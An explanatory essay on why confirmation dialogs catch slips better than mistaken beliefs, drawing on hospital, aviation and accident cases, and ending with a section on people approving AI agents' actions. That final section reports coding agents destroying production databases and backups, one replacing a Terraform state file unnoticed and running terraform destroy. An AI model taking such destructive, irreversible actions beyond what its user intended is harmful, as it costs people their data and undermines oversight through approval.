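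The wrong-patient trials offer no evidence on whether retyping catches mistakes. Suppose a doctor wrongly concludes that a patient has a bacterial infection and orders an antibiotic. The doctor has the right record open and types the right initials, gender and age. She has no reason to withdraw the order, and if she later changes her mind, she won't place it for another patient. The error wouldn't be counted with or without re-entry, so the 41 percent reduction doesn't cover errors of this kind.

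Other versions of the measure can pick up some mistakes. One described by Spector and colleagues counts orders that a clinician withdraws and replaces with a different dose for the same patient. The original order may have been a slip, or the clinician may not have known the right dose. These corrections are common. In one health system's records for 2018, clinicians changed a detail such as the dose or frequency nearly ten times as often as they moved an order to another patient. But a doctor who still believes the wrong dose is right doesn't correct it, so this measure doesn't count her error either.

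Another project, reported by AHRQ (2022), tested a check on the reason for a drug. At two health systems, an alert appeared if a clinician prescribed one of the study drugs to a patient whose record listed no matching medical problem. Wrong-drug events declined after the alerts began, but wrong-patient events did not change significantly. This fits the idea that a check mainly catches errors related to the information it presents. However, the wrong-drug count again included only prescriptions that clinicians withdrew within minutes.

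## Why does a mistaken judgment pass the same check?

The doctor who orders an antibiotic for an infection her patient doesn't have would pass even a check that made her type the drug's name. Such a check has her compare the order with what she means to order, and the two match.

### What a person can compare

Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005), in *Prospective issues for error detection*, review research on how people discover their own errors and give intention the central role. In a slip, the action conflicts with the intention, so the person can notice the error from the action itself or later from its outcome. In a mistake, the action agrees with the plan, so the person can discover the error only through the outcome. In one of their examples, someone making coffee who absent-mindedly pours milk into the machine may see the milk and stop. But someone who wrongly thinks the water has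 to boil before it goes in will see nothing wrong with what she is doing, because it matches her plan.

A confirmation step comes after the request but before the outcome, when the person can still compare the action with her intention. That comparison is enough to expose a slip. To expose a mistake, the step has to give her some reason beyond that comparison to doubt her belief. She has to pay attention to the step, and it has to show her something that would look different if her belief were false.

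The administrator who thinks "sales" is a spare copy sees the same name in the dialog whether the database is a spare or the only copy. If she is 95 percent sure that it's a spare before typing the name, she should still be 95 percent sure afterward. Now suppose the dialog also shows that someone wrote to the database within the last hour, and that this is true of 2 percent of spare copies and 90 percent of databases in use. By Bayes' rule, the probability that "sales" is a spare falls to about 30 percent. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies to any check. Information that is equally likely to appear whether she is right or wrong gives her no reason to change her mind.

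The friction of typing or waiting keeps her attention on the dialog, and the hospital trials suggest that this prevents many slips. But the extra effort gives her no new information about the database.

Effort alone could stop a mistake in one case, when she already knows something that contradicts her belief but hasn't thought of it. Woods and colleagues call this inert knowledge. If a coworker mentioned last week that the finance team had started using "sales", typing the name might take long enough for her to remember. The extra time can't help if she never heard that the finance team was using it.

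Good evidence isn't always enough either. Woods and colleagues describe fixation, in which people stick to an early assessment and miss or explain away the signs against it. An administrator who sees that someone wrote to "sales" an hour ago might decide it was only the nightly backup running late. Some of this discounting is sensible, because many systems produce frequent false alarms, and a person who took every one seriously would get little done.

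### The repository with 54,000 stars

HTTPie is a command-line tool for sending requests to web services. By early 2022 its GitHub repository had 54,000 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. In *How we lost 54k GitHub stars*, HTTPie's maintainer describes how he accidentally made the repository private. When a repository becomes private, GitHub permanently deletes its stars and its list of watchers, the people who get notifications about it.

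The maintainer had meant to hide the HTTPie organisation's profile README, the introductory text that GitHub can display on a profile page. GitHub keeps this text in a repository with a special name, which is the account name for a user but ".github" for an organisation (a shared account). He had just hidden the empty README on his personal profile by making jkbrzt/jkbrzt private. Not realising that organisations followed a different naming rule, he then made httpie/cli private instead of httpie/.github. He thought he was in a repository with no content and no stars.

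By Reason's definition this is a rule-based mistake, because he applied a good rule where it didn't hold. The confirmation box warned him that he would permanently lose all stars and watchers. But he already knew that making a repository private does this, and he saw no harm in it for a repository that had none. He complains that the box looked the same for an empty repository as for one with a decade of history. If so, the warning couldn't help him tell which kind he was in. He had also presumably just accepted the same warning for his personal README, where it was a false alarm.

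He quotes the warnings in the dialog but doesn't mention having to type the repository's name. One version of GitHub's *Setting repository visibility* has the owner type the name, while the version online in July 2026 replaces the typing with clicks. He says GitHub changed the dialog shortly after he published his account, so he may well have had to type the name, but the documents don't establish whether he did.

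Having to type the repository's name would have been an odd check for him, because his false belief was about names. Someone who believes that a certain repository holds the README will type that repository's name without hesitating. Yet the rule for users, strictly applied, gives httpie/httpie, and he doesn't explain how he got from there to httpie/cli. A name typed from memory might not have matched, but one copied from the dialog would have matched regardless of what he believed.

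The case is also a less clear example of a mistake than it first appears. The maintainer writes that his brain went into "auto-pilot mode" because he was only repeating a harmless action. That sounds like Norman's capture error, in which a familiar routine takes over. Whether it counts as a slip depends on how broadly we describe his intention. He meant to hide an empty README and hid a popular project instead, which is a slip, but he also meant to make the repository in front of him private and did so, which makes it a mistake.

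Both descriptions are accurate, so the more useful question is what would have stopped him. If he wasn't reading at all, enough friction to make him look at the name might have worked, since "cli" is an unlikely name for a profile README under either rule. He thinks he needed something specific to break the routine, such as the number of people about to be affected. His story is therefore good evidence that a warning can fail because it looks the same in harmless and disastrous cases. It is weaker evidence that an attentive person with a false belief will pass a typed-name check, because he may not have been paying attention and may not have typed anything.

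### How often people notice their own errors

If mistakes don't conflict with intentions, people should find them harder to notice than slips. Psychologists have tested this by asking people to think aloud while they work and counting the errors they catch without help. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998), a master's thesis by a US Air Force officer, summarises the main experiments.

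Allwood (1984) had 16 people solve two statistical problems. They noticed 87 percent of their execution errors, which correspond roughly to slips, but only 52 percent of their errors in choosing a solution method, which are mistakes. Nearly all of the gap came from errors they recognised suddenly, which made up 64 percent of execution errors but only 23 percent of method errors. They caught similar shares of both types by becoming suspicious of a result that looked odd, 22 percent of execution errors and 26 percent of method errors.

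Allwood also counted the errors that people found through standard checks, which they made without any particular suspicion. These checks caught 2 percent of execution errors and 5 percent of method errors. A confirmation box resembles a standard check because it appears whether or not anything is wrong. But the figures may be low partly because people seldom checked, so they don't show how many errors a compulsory check would catch.

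Rizzo and colleagues (1987) ran a similar experiment with 16 people using a database, a task closer to the administrator's work. They made 1,277 errors and noticed 1,097. In the first condition, the tasks varied in complexity over four sessions. In the second, people had to find a different item each time in the same record. The percentages below come from Alexander's summary, with the first condition before the slash and the second after it.

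| How people found the error | Slips and lapses | Rule-based mistakes | Knowledge-based mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden recognition | 72 / 82 | 42 / 82 | 15 / 29 |
| Standard check | 7 / 5 | 9 / 3 | 10 / 2 |
| Suspicion | 4 / 4 | 35 / 10 | 57 / 37 |
| Not found | 16 / 5 | 14 / 6 | 18 / 32 |

These results suggest that people can see some of their own mistakes. In the first condition, people missed slips and lapses, rule-based mistakes, and knowledge-based mistakes at about the same rate. In the second, they missed far more knowledge-based mistakes but caught rule-based mistakes as reliably as slips and lapses. Lapses, or forgotten steps, are especially hard to notice, so combining them with slips may have raised that category's rate of missed errors and hidden part of the difference between slips and mistakes.

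However, people found the types of error in different ways. Suspicion led them to only 4 percent of the slips and lapses in each condition, but to 57 percent of the knowledge-based mistakes in the first condition and 37 percent in the second. This fits the idea that people usually discover a mistake when something about the result seems wrong. Rule-based mistakes fit less well, since people recognised 82 percent of them suddenly in the second condition. But Blavier and colleagues' description of sudden recognition includes people who react to a strange result and immediately guess the cause, so some of these discoveries may have depended on results too.

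Outside the laboratory, people often need somebody else to point out a mistake. Blavier and colleagues cite Woods (1984), who found that operators easily detected their own errors of execution but needed an outsider to detect their errors of diagnosis. They also cite experiments by Doireau and colleagues (1997), in which observers noticed other people's mistakes more easily than their slips. This reverses the usual order, but it makes sense if people detect errors by comparison. An observer may not share the operator's false belief, so she can see that the plan is wrong. But she often doesn't know what the operator meant to do, so a slip can look like a deliberate choice.

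A check also has to compare the work with the right thing. In a hospital study by Barker (1962), which Alexander describes, an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, including omitted doses, wrong doses and drugs that no doctor had ordered. The nurses noticed none of them. They worked from medication cards, and once the cards were in use, nobody compared them again with the doctors' original orders. A nurse who gave exactly what a wrong card listed would find no error by checking her work against the card.

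### Evidence from aviation

In her own study, Alexander analysed 245 incidents on commercial passenger flights that crew members had voluntarily reported to a US safety programme. Where she could tell who had noticed the error, the pattern was similar for slips and mistakes, which seems at first to contradict the argument.

| Who noticed | Slips | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| The person who made the error | 14% | 19% |
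| The other crew member | 26% | 22% |
| Air traffic control | 60% | 56% |
| Other ground staff | 0% | 3% |

The differences, including those for lapses, were not statistically significant. If anything, people caught slightly more of their own mistakes than of their own slips. Alexander was also surprised that crew members had noticed 12 of their own 24 knowledge-based errors but only 3 of their 29 rule-based ones. She suggests that people working out an unfamiliar problem feel unsure and look for signs that they are wrong, whereas people applying a familiar rule feel confident and don't. The HTTPie maintainer, who had just used his rule successfully, would belong to the confident group.

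The reports can't show how often people detect each type of error, though, because they include only errors that somebody noticed. Many slips are also absent because pilots corrected them at once and had nothing to report, which helps explain why pilots rarely caught the slips that were reported. Crews had a particular reason to file when a controller had seen a violation, because reporting could spare them a penalty. This helps explain why controllers appear so often in the table.

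One of the incidents shows why the original argument still has force. Air traffic control cleared an aircraft to descend to 8,000 feet. The captain understood this and meant to set 8,000 on the altitude alerter, but he entered 3,000. He could have caught the slip by glancing at the display, because it didn't match what he intended. If he had misheard the clearance as 3,000, he would have made the same entry, but checking the display or having to retype "3000" would have reassured him. As Alexander points out, a pilot who misunderstands a clearance can't detect the resulting error, because the action agrees with the clearance as he understood it. The controller knows what clearance she gave, so she can detect the error.

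In these cockpits, routine checks caught 37 of the 120 errors that a crew member noticed, more than any other cue did. *Error detection* (Nyssen and Blavier, 2006) found a similar pattern in accident reports from anaesthetists at two Belgian university hospitals, where people discovered errors mainly through routine monitoring. A typed-name dialog is just as routine, but it gives the person only her own request to check, whereas an altimeter or a blood pressure reading shows the current state of the aircraft or patient.

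### When the outcome comes too late

People do find many of their mistakes, often because a result looks wrong. A defender of confirmation steps could fairly argue that when people can redo their work, mistakes aren't much more dangerous than slips, since people will catch most of them in the end. In Allwood's experiment, a person who chose the wrong method could see an implausible answer and start again.

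It is much less comforting when the action is irreversible. Woods and colleagues quote Rasmussen's view that recovering from an error depends on whether people can observe and reverse its effects. They describe a recovery interval, the time in which someone can correct an error before it does harm. For a permanent deletion, that interval ends when the user clicks the final confirmation.

The HTTPie maintainer discovered his error fairly quickly, and he discovered it from the outcome, as Blavier and colleagues would expect. When he went back to the organisation's page, the empty README was still there and the most popular repository had disappeared. GitHub was still removing the stars and watchers, which took half an hour, and he couldn't stop the process or make the repository public again until it had finished. All he could do was write to GitHub's support staff and refresh the page while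 the star count fell to zero. GitHub declined to restore the stars, although it had done so for one of its own projects after a similar accident.

He was lucky to get such a clear sign, because the outcome of a mistake can look like success until somebody tests the belief behind it. When the administrator deletes the supposed spare copy, she expects "sales" to vanish from the list, and it does. Nothing looks strange until somebody needs the data, perhaps at the end of the month. If she had meant to delete "sales-test" and clicked the wrong row, she would probably see "sales-test" still in the list.

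The figures from Allwood and Rizzo don't separate the errors that people noticed before completing an action from those they noticed afterwards, and a confirmation step can only add to the first number. *Detection of Everyday Errors* describes nearly 600 slips and mistakes from Sellen's diary study, and people seem to have noticed more of these afterwards. By Alexander's account of Sellen's work, they detected 39.5 percent of errors from the outcome and 11.2 percent from the action itself. These percentages combine slips and mistakes, so they don't give a rate for mistakes alone, but they do suggest that even a high rate of eventual discovery is weak evidence of what people will notice while a dialog is open.

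Some tasks reveal part of the outcome in time to correct a mistake. For example, Amazon makes owners empty a storage bucket before deleting it, so an owner who wrongly believes the bucket is empty can discover the files first.

### How the mix of errors changes the result

How much a confirmation step achieves overall depends on the errors that reach it. Let *s* be the share of those errors that are slips, and treat the rest as mistakes, since a person who forgets to request an action never sees the dialog. Let *d_s* be the fraction of slips that the step catches and *d_m* the fraction of mistakes. Then:

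share caught = *s* · *d_s* + (1 − *s*) · *d_m*

Suppose *d_s* is 41 percent, the reduction that re-entry achieved in the wrong-patient trial, and *d_m* is zero. If 60 of every 100 errors are slips, the step catches 24.6 of them. If only 10 are slips, it catches 4.1, even though the dialog and the care people take with it are the same.

We assume the step catches no mistakes, because the trial didn't measure them. The true figure may be slightly higher, since some people remember a relevant fact while typing, so the next table also gives the result if the step catches one mistake in ten. The middle row uses the proportion in Alexander's incidents, which included 49 slips and 94 mistakes.

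| Slips per 100 errors | Caught if *d_m* is 0 | Caught if *d_m* is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 24.6 | 28.6 |
| 34 | 13.9 | 20.5 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 13.1 |

If 60 of every 100 errors are slips, raising *d_s* by one percentage point catches more errors than raising *d_m* by the same amount. If only 10 are slips, raising *d_m* by a point catches nine times as many errors as raising *d_s* by a point. A team whose errors are mostly false beliefs should therefore improve what the dialog tells people before making them type more, even if this raises the detection rate only slightly.

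The formula counts errors, not the damage they do. If 60 slips each do one unit of damage and 40 mistakes each do five, the total is 260 units, and catching 24.6 slips prevents about 9 percent of it. Mistakes don't necessarily do more damage than slips, however. Wiegmann and Shappell (1997), cited by Alexander, found mistakes in similar proportions of major and minor US Navy and Marine Corps aviation accidents, 57.9 and 54.9 percent.

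Catching slips also changes the mix of errors that get through. In the example with 60 slips and 40 mistakes, the confirmation step leaves 35.4 slips and all 40 mistakes, so mistakes become the majority. Investigators who study only the accidents that happened despite a confirmation will tend to see a lot of mistaken judgments, even where the step prevents many slips.

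## What do accidents with confirmation steps show?

Accident investigators can often find out what a person believed when she confirmed an action and compare it with what was on her screen, which the hospital trials couldn't do. Four well-documented accidents allow that comparison. In three of them, the confirmation step seems to have failed to correct a false belief. The fourth began with a slip that two pop-ups failed to catch.

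### The missile alert in Hawaii

On the morning of 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. An officer at the state's Emergency Management Agency had sent the alert during a drill, and the agency took 38 minutes to issue a proper correction.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting and telephone networks, investigated how this happened. According to *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), a night-shift supervisor phoned the incoming day shift unannounced, pretending to be US Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the middle came from the script for a real attack and included "This is not a drill." In a written statement, the officer said he heard that sentence but not the word "exercise". He picked the live alert from a menu that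 also listed test alerts. When the software displayed "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", he clicked yes.

Wiley criticises the prompt because it used the same words for tests and live alerts and did not show the officer the message again. Both are real flaws, but neither would have mattered to someone who thought a missile was coming. He needed to know that the call was a drill, and the software could not provide that information. The state's own inquiry, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), found that everyone else on the shift had clearly heard "exercise".

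This account treats the error as a mistake, but the agency first described it differently. Four days after the alert, the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Alerting* (2018) repeated the agency's explanation that a team member had issued an actual alert instead of a test alert. That sounds like a slip, like clicking the wrong row. The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so Wiley couldn't say whether he had believed in the attack or had known about the drill and chosen the wrong menu item. In the officer's favour, he correctly remembered that the recording contained "This is not a drill." The FCC accepted that he thought the threat was real in its final report, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* (2018). Oliveira adds that he had confused drills with real events at least twice before. That fits a mistake better than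 a slip, although it comes from colleagues who had been unhappy with his work for ten years.

The classification determines which remedy would have worked. Oliveira recommended that the prompt name the action by asking whether the officer wanted to send a "Real World Ballistic Missile Alert". An officer who had picked the wrong menu item would have a good chance of noticing the error, but one who believed the attack was real would answer yes.

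Oliveira also recommended requiring a supervisor's password. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told senators that a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, because only one person thought the attack was real. The same reasoning applies to slips. The FCC also addressed the source of the belief by advising agencies to stop using the phrase "this is not a drill" in drills (Associated Press, *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice on Alert Drills*, 2018).

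Extra typing would also have been a poor choice here because it would have delayed real alerts, and the agency's checklist put sending the alert among the tasks for the first five minutes after a warning.

### Three reviewers with the same wrong belief

Citibank handled loan payments for the cosmetics company Revlon. In August 2020 it had to send Revlon's lenders $7.8 million in interest, as Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains. It also sent them roughly $900 million of its own money, paying off loans that weren't due for another three years.

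The bank's payment software, Flexcube, had no simple way to pay only the interest in this transaction. Employees had to enter the payment as if Revlon were repaying the loan, then redirect the principal to an internal account to keep it in the bank. According to Cadwalader's *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough*, Flexcube wired out any payment unless the user overrode that default. Lowenstein Sandler's *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan* describes the resulting screen, on which the user had clearly directed "PRINCIPAL" to an internal ledger account.

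The judgment in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (Furman, 2021) found that filling in the principal field wasn't enough, and that users also had to fill in two other fields, labelled "FRONT" and "FUND". All three employees who handled the payment believed that the principal field was sufficient.

Citibank's "six-eye" procedure required three people. According to Armstrong Teasdale's *Multimillion-Dollar Mistake*, a maker enters the payment, a checker verifies it and an approver reviews it one last time. The approver wrote back that the principal was going to the internal account, so he had evidently considered what went wrong and doesn't seem to have approved out of habit. He checked the field he thought mattered and it contained what he expected, so looking at it for longer would only have reassured him.

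Flexcube then warned that funds would leave the bank and asked whether to continue, but it didn't give the amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the same warning would have appeared if the employees had filled in every field correctly. The warning had the same weakness as the box that HTTPie's maintainer accepted. A warning that $900 million was about to leave would have contradicted what all three employees believed.

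Adding reviewers is a common response to errors like this, and some arithmetic shows when it helps. Let *m* be the chance that one reviewer misses an error, *n* the number of reviewers, and *c* the share of errors that look right to all of them because they hold the same false belief. If they otherwise miss errors independently, then:

share missed by everyone = *c* + (1 − *c*) · *m*ⁿ

A second person would probably have stopped the Hawaii missile alert, because the other officers had heard the recording for themselves and understood it differently. A second and a third person didn't stop Citibank's Revlon payment, because the reviewers shared one wrong idea of how the software worked. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose each reviewer misses one error in ten. If they share no mistaken beliefs, three reviewers together miss one error in a thousand. If 5 percent of errors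 rest on a belief they all share, they miss about 5.1 percent, about fifty times as many. A fourth reviewer with the same training would reduce that only to about 5.0 percent.

Furman found that the employees filled in the form as they meant to but had the rule wrong. His findings don't support Dickinson Law's description of the payment as a "fat finger" mistake, which usually means hitting the wrong key. The error might have counted as a lapse if the employees had known about the other two fields and forgotten them.

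Citibank discovered the error the next day. The lenders had little reason to suspect one, since the payments matched to the penny what Revlon owed them. Furman ruled that the lenders could keep the money they had refused to return, about $500 million, but his decision was later overturned.

### The wrong identifiers at Atlassian

Atlassian sells software that teams use to plan and document their work, and each customer's products and data sit on a "site". In April 2022, its engineers ran a script that was supposed to delete one old app from some of these sites, but it deleted the sites themselves. Atlassian (2022) reports that the script deleted 883 sites, belonging to 775 customers, within 23 minutes.

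One team at Atlassian had asked another to deactivate the app, but the script was given a list of identifiers for whole sites. The deletion interface accepted identifiers for both apps and sites, and it deleted whichever it was given without warning which kind it was about to delete. The script went through Atlassian's normal peer review, but the reviewers concentrated on which interface it called and how, and didn't check the identifiers. With the right list, the script they approved would apparently have worked.

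The engineers who ran the script believed that the list identified apps, and they saw nothing on their screens to contradict this. Yet the system could tell that the list identified sites, because it had to distinguish sites from apps to delete them. A warning that the script would delete 883 customer sites would have given the engineers a reason to stop. Having to retype the identifiers wouldn't have helped, because they would have copied them from the same wrong list.

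The engineers who ran the script made a mistake rather than a slip, because they did what they meant to do on the basis of a false belief. Whoever supplied the list may have made a slip by accidentally sending the wrong one, or a mistake by thinking that the job called for site identifiers. Atlassian blamed miscommunication, which could mean either. One person's slip can therefore give the next person a false belief, so a check that is good at catching slips has to come before the handover.

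According to Atlassian's first account, reported in iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"*, the engineers also ran the script in the wrong mode, which deleted sites permanently instead of marking them for deletion so that they could be recovered. Atlassian then put the number of affected customers at about 400, little more than half the later figure. It restored the sites from backups, and later concluded that it should either prohibit such deletions or put several layers of protection around them.

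### The trader and the 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London desk wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order form had one field for the basket's value and another for its quantity in units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). The error was a slip because the trader intended the right trade but typed the number into the wrong field.

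The trader checked the order before sending it, but looked at a field that was wrong that morning. The field normally displayed the basket's value, calculated from an outside price feed. The feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, that was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. With a single click, the trader dismissed all the warnings that allowed an override. The warning about the size of the whole basket should have been the most useful, but the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that it was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing prices, stated only that the value "cannot be found".

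Some of the limits were hard blocks, which traders couldn't override, and these cancelled $248 billion of the order. The trader then clicked OK on a final box that showed the value of the remaining order as about $196 billion, nearly 3,400 times what the trader intended.

It's hard to know why the trader didn't notice that figure. The trader had already looked at the order and apparently seen the right amount, so by then the slip had produced a false belief. Familiarity with the warning may also have contributed. After a smaller incident in 2020, a trader on the desk said the warning pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with prices and market data.

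The Citigroup trader found the error about 15 minutes after entering the order, while looking at a different screen that displayed the desk's overall exposure. The screen should have shown a long position of about $1.1 billion, but it showed a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. By the time the trader cancelled the order, the bank's trading algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

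A better form of friction could have caught this slip. If the software had made the trader retype the intended value and compared it with the order's total, 58 million would not have matched $196 billion. A check against the quantity field would have passed, because that field also contained 58,000,000.

The Financial Conduct Authority put more weight on a hard limit. Citigroup's New York desk had one that cancelled any basket worth more than $4 billion, and the regulator found that the same limit in London would have stopped the whole order. Such a limit works whether or not the trader is paying attention, and it stops mistakes as well as slips. It would have blocked the order even if the trader had believed that a client wanted to sell $58 billion of shares. But it would not stop smaller errors. If the trader had typed $580 million in the correct field, the order would have been ten times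 too large and still far below the limit.

### Where the missing fact was

In each accident, one fact would probably have stopped the person who confirmed the action.

| Accident | The missing fact | Where it was at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | The call was a drill | Colleagues knew, but the alert software didn't have it |
| Revlon | About $900 million would leave the bank | In the payment details, but not in the warning |
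| Atlassian | The identifiers belonged to whole sites | In the system, but not displayed |
| Citigroup | The order was worth $196 billion | In the final confirmation box |

Better wording might have prevented the Revlon and Atlassian accidents, because the software could have displayed the missing fact. No wording could have supplied the missing fact in Hawaii, where the officer needed to hear from another person. The trader at Citigroup clicked OK even though the fact was displayed, so putting the amount into Flexcube's warning wouldn't have guaranteed that anyone at Citibank noticed it. But a single large number in a rare warning would have had a better chance of being noticed than one that followed a list of 711 warnings.

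None of these systems made anybody type a name, so the accidents don't directly test typed-name confirmation. The Hawaii officer and the Citibank employees had to click, the Citigroup trader had to click twice, and Atlassian's engineers got no warning. Given what they believed, it seems very likely that the Hawaii officer would have typed "ballistic missile alert" if the software had asked him to, and that the Citibank employees would have retyped the number of the internal account. But having to type out the order's value might well have made the Citigroup trader notice it.

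### Why accidents can't give a success rate

Investigators study these cases because the checks failed. Suppose one bank's confirmation step stops 99 of every 100 wrong payments and another's stops 50. If each bank publishes a report on one disastrous payment, the two reports could be identical. To compare the steps, we would need to know how many wrong payments each had stopped, but people rarely write a report when an employee reads a warning and presses Cancel.

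Companies could collect some of these figures, but don't always do so. Citigroup's internal auditors found in 2020 that managers weren't monitoring how traders overrode warnings in the order system, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. Even with a log of overrides, someone would have to work out which of them were errors. In Hawaii, Oliveira counted 26 successful practice runs before the false alert, but that count would include any run in which an officer chose the live alert, read the prompt and clicked no.

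We can't conclude much from the mix of errors in these cases either. Three of the four look like mistakes, as we would expect if confirmation steps stop some of the slips. These four also became well known because their consequences were so large, whereas a regulator won't investigate a clerk who confirms deleting the wrong folder and restores it from a backup ten minutes later.

The evidence about what people believed also varies in quality. It is best for Revlon, where the judge held a six-day trial. For Hawaii it rests largely on a written statement from an officer who had good reason to explain himself, and for Atlassian on the company's own account. The investigators' claims about what would have prevented each accident are even less certain. McGinnis may well be right that a second officer would have stopped the missile alert, but the other officers already knew there was no missile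 when they described what they had understood. None of them had to decide whether to hold back the warning while a colleague insisted that an attack was under way.

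## What changes when an AI agent proposes the action?

The second officer McGinnis wanted for Hawaii's missile alerts would have had to judge an action a colleague had chosen. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions has much the same job.

When an administrator deletes a database herself, she knows which one she meant to delete and can compare the dialog with that. When an agent proposes the deletion, the approver may have asked only for a tidier server, so she has no intention about the "sales" database to check the request against. She has to work out what the agent's command will do and decide whether she wants that.

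### Three places for an error

Suppose an agent proposes to delete "sales", the only copy of the company's orders. The error may start in the agent's plan, which treats "sales" as a spare copy. It may also lie in the approver's understanding, if she also thinks it is a spare or approves out of habit. Or it may lie only in her click, if she means to refuse but hits Allow.

Making the approver type the database's name mainly prevents accidental approvals, since nobody types "sales" by accident while trying to click Refuse. It doesn't change the agent's plan. It may help her understand the action a little by making her look at the name, as re-entry seems to have done for clinicians. But the clinicians knew which patient they wanted, so seeing the wrong name was enough to alert them. An approver who reads "sales" also has to know what the database holds to recognize a mistake.

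Let *u* be the chance that an approver is willing to allow a harmful action, whether she misjudged it or never judged it, and let *k* be the chance that she accidentally allows one she meant to refuse. Then:

share of harmful actions allowed = *u* + (1 − *u*) · *k*

With invented values of 50 percent for *u* and 2 percent for *k*, she allows 51 of every 100 harmful actions. If typing the name prevented every accidental click, she would still allow 50. Reducing *u* to 45 percent while leaving *k* at 2 percent would lower the total to about 46.

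An approver has one advantage over someone checking her own work. Like the observers in the experiments by Doireau and colleagues, the approver may not share the false assumption behind the plan. But this advantage depends on her having her own information about the database. If everything she knows about "sales" comes from the agent's explanation, she is likely to repeat its errors, much as Citibank's three reviewers all misunderstood the payment software in the same way.

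### One command, two effects

Even an approver who reads every character of a command may not be able to tell what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove a project's build files and compile it again. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, a routine pair of commands. What `make clean` deletes depends on a project file called the Makefile. The paper compares two projects in which the request and the command are identical. In one, `make clean` would delete only the `build` folder, whose contents the compiler can recreate. In the other, it would delete the source code and the project's entire history.

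Wu and colleagues also tested automated approvers on this problem. They built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that deleted or overwrote files, and paired each with a safe version that had the same command but a harmless tool. Approvers that relied on the command's text blocked both the dangerous and the safe versions. A person might do better, because she may know the project or open the Makefile. But if she looks only at the command, she has no more information than the software did.

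Running a project's tests can also be harmless or disastrous depending on a setting elsewhere. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt the incident offline based on the cause given in the original report, a database shared between development work and the live site. In their version, an agent has to fix a bug in a project whose tests use the live database. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database instead, the live data survived all 15 sessions. The rebuild can't prove what happened at Replit.

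Agents often make this ordinary kind of mistake. Wang and colleagues studied 72 incidents that had caused real-world harm and found no attacker in 62 of them. In those cases, the agents were doing what their task required and missed a hazard like the shared database.

Sometimes the command contains the crucial detail, but only an expert would recognise it. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a developer who connected Claude Opus 5 directly to his website's production database. The agent used the database tool Prisma to run `prisma migrate diff`, a command whose name suggests a comparison. To make the comparison, Prisma uses a scratch copy called a shadow database, which it empties first. The agent had specified the production database as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied all 22 tables. To catch the error,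 an approver would have had to know that Prisma empties the shadow database and recognise that the setting pointed to production.

Requiring approval for the exact command doesn't show the approver which files the command will delete. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) discusses an agent that wrongly expanded `$HOME`, a shorthand for the user's personal folder, and ran a command that deleted the folder's contents. The agent's error resembles a slip, but an approver who allowed the command because she expected it to delete something else would have made a mistake.

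### How Alexey Grigorev lost his database

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published as alexeyondata, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes how he lost a production database in February 2026. It belonged to his organisation, DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. He was moving a different website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, and `terraform destroy` deletes the resources on that list.

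Grigorev added the new website to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude Code had recommended keeping the two apart. He had recently changed computers and left the state file, Terraform's record of existing infrastructure, on the old one. When the agent ran Terraform on the new computer without that file, Terraform started to build everything again. Grigorev saw a long list of resources being created, asked why, and cancelled the operation, but Terraform had already made some duplicates.

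He asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. The agent reported that it had found them and was deleting them. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder, including its state file, to the new computer and pointed the agent to it so the agent could compare the two sets of resources. He didn't notice the agent unpack the folder and replace the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform.

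The agent then said it would switch to `terraform destroy` because Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it go ahead, still believing that it would delete only the duplicates. The command deleted the network, the servers, the database holding two and a half years of students' work, and the automated backups he had been relying on.

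It is unclear whether he clicked anything. He mentions no permission request from Claude Code in his account, and his timeline refers to a Terraform "auto-approve" command. Terraform normally lists what it will destroy and waits for someone to type "yes", but the auto-approve option skips the wait. Nolan (2026) notes in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that Claude Code's users can choose which actions require their permission, but doesn't give the coder's settings. The coder certainly had the agent's explanation and the opportunity to stop it.

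Having to type "yes" probably wouldn't have saved him, since he agreed with the plan as he understood it. Typing a name might not have helped either, because the new website and the course platform shared one setup, and its name would have matched what he thought he was deleting.

Reading Terraform's list would have given him a better chance. He had already stopped the agent once that evening because a list showed far more new resources than he expected. But this time he expected duplicates of the course platform's own infrastructure, and their descriptions could have looked much like the originals'. The database's age or size would have been harder to explain away, because a duplicate made an hour earlier couldn't hold two and a half years of homework.

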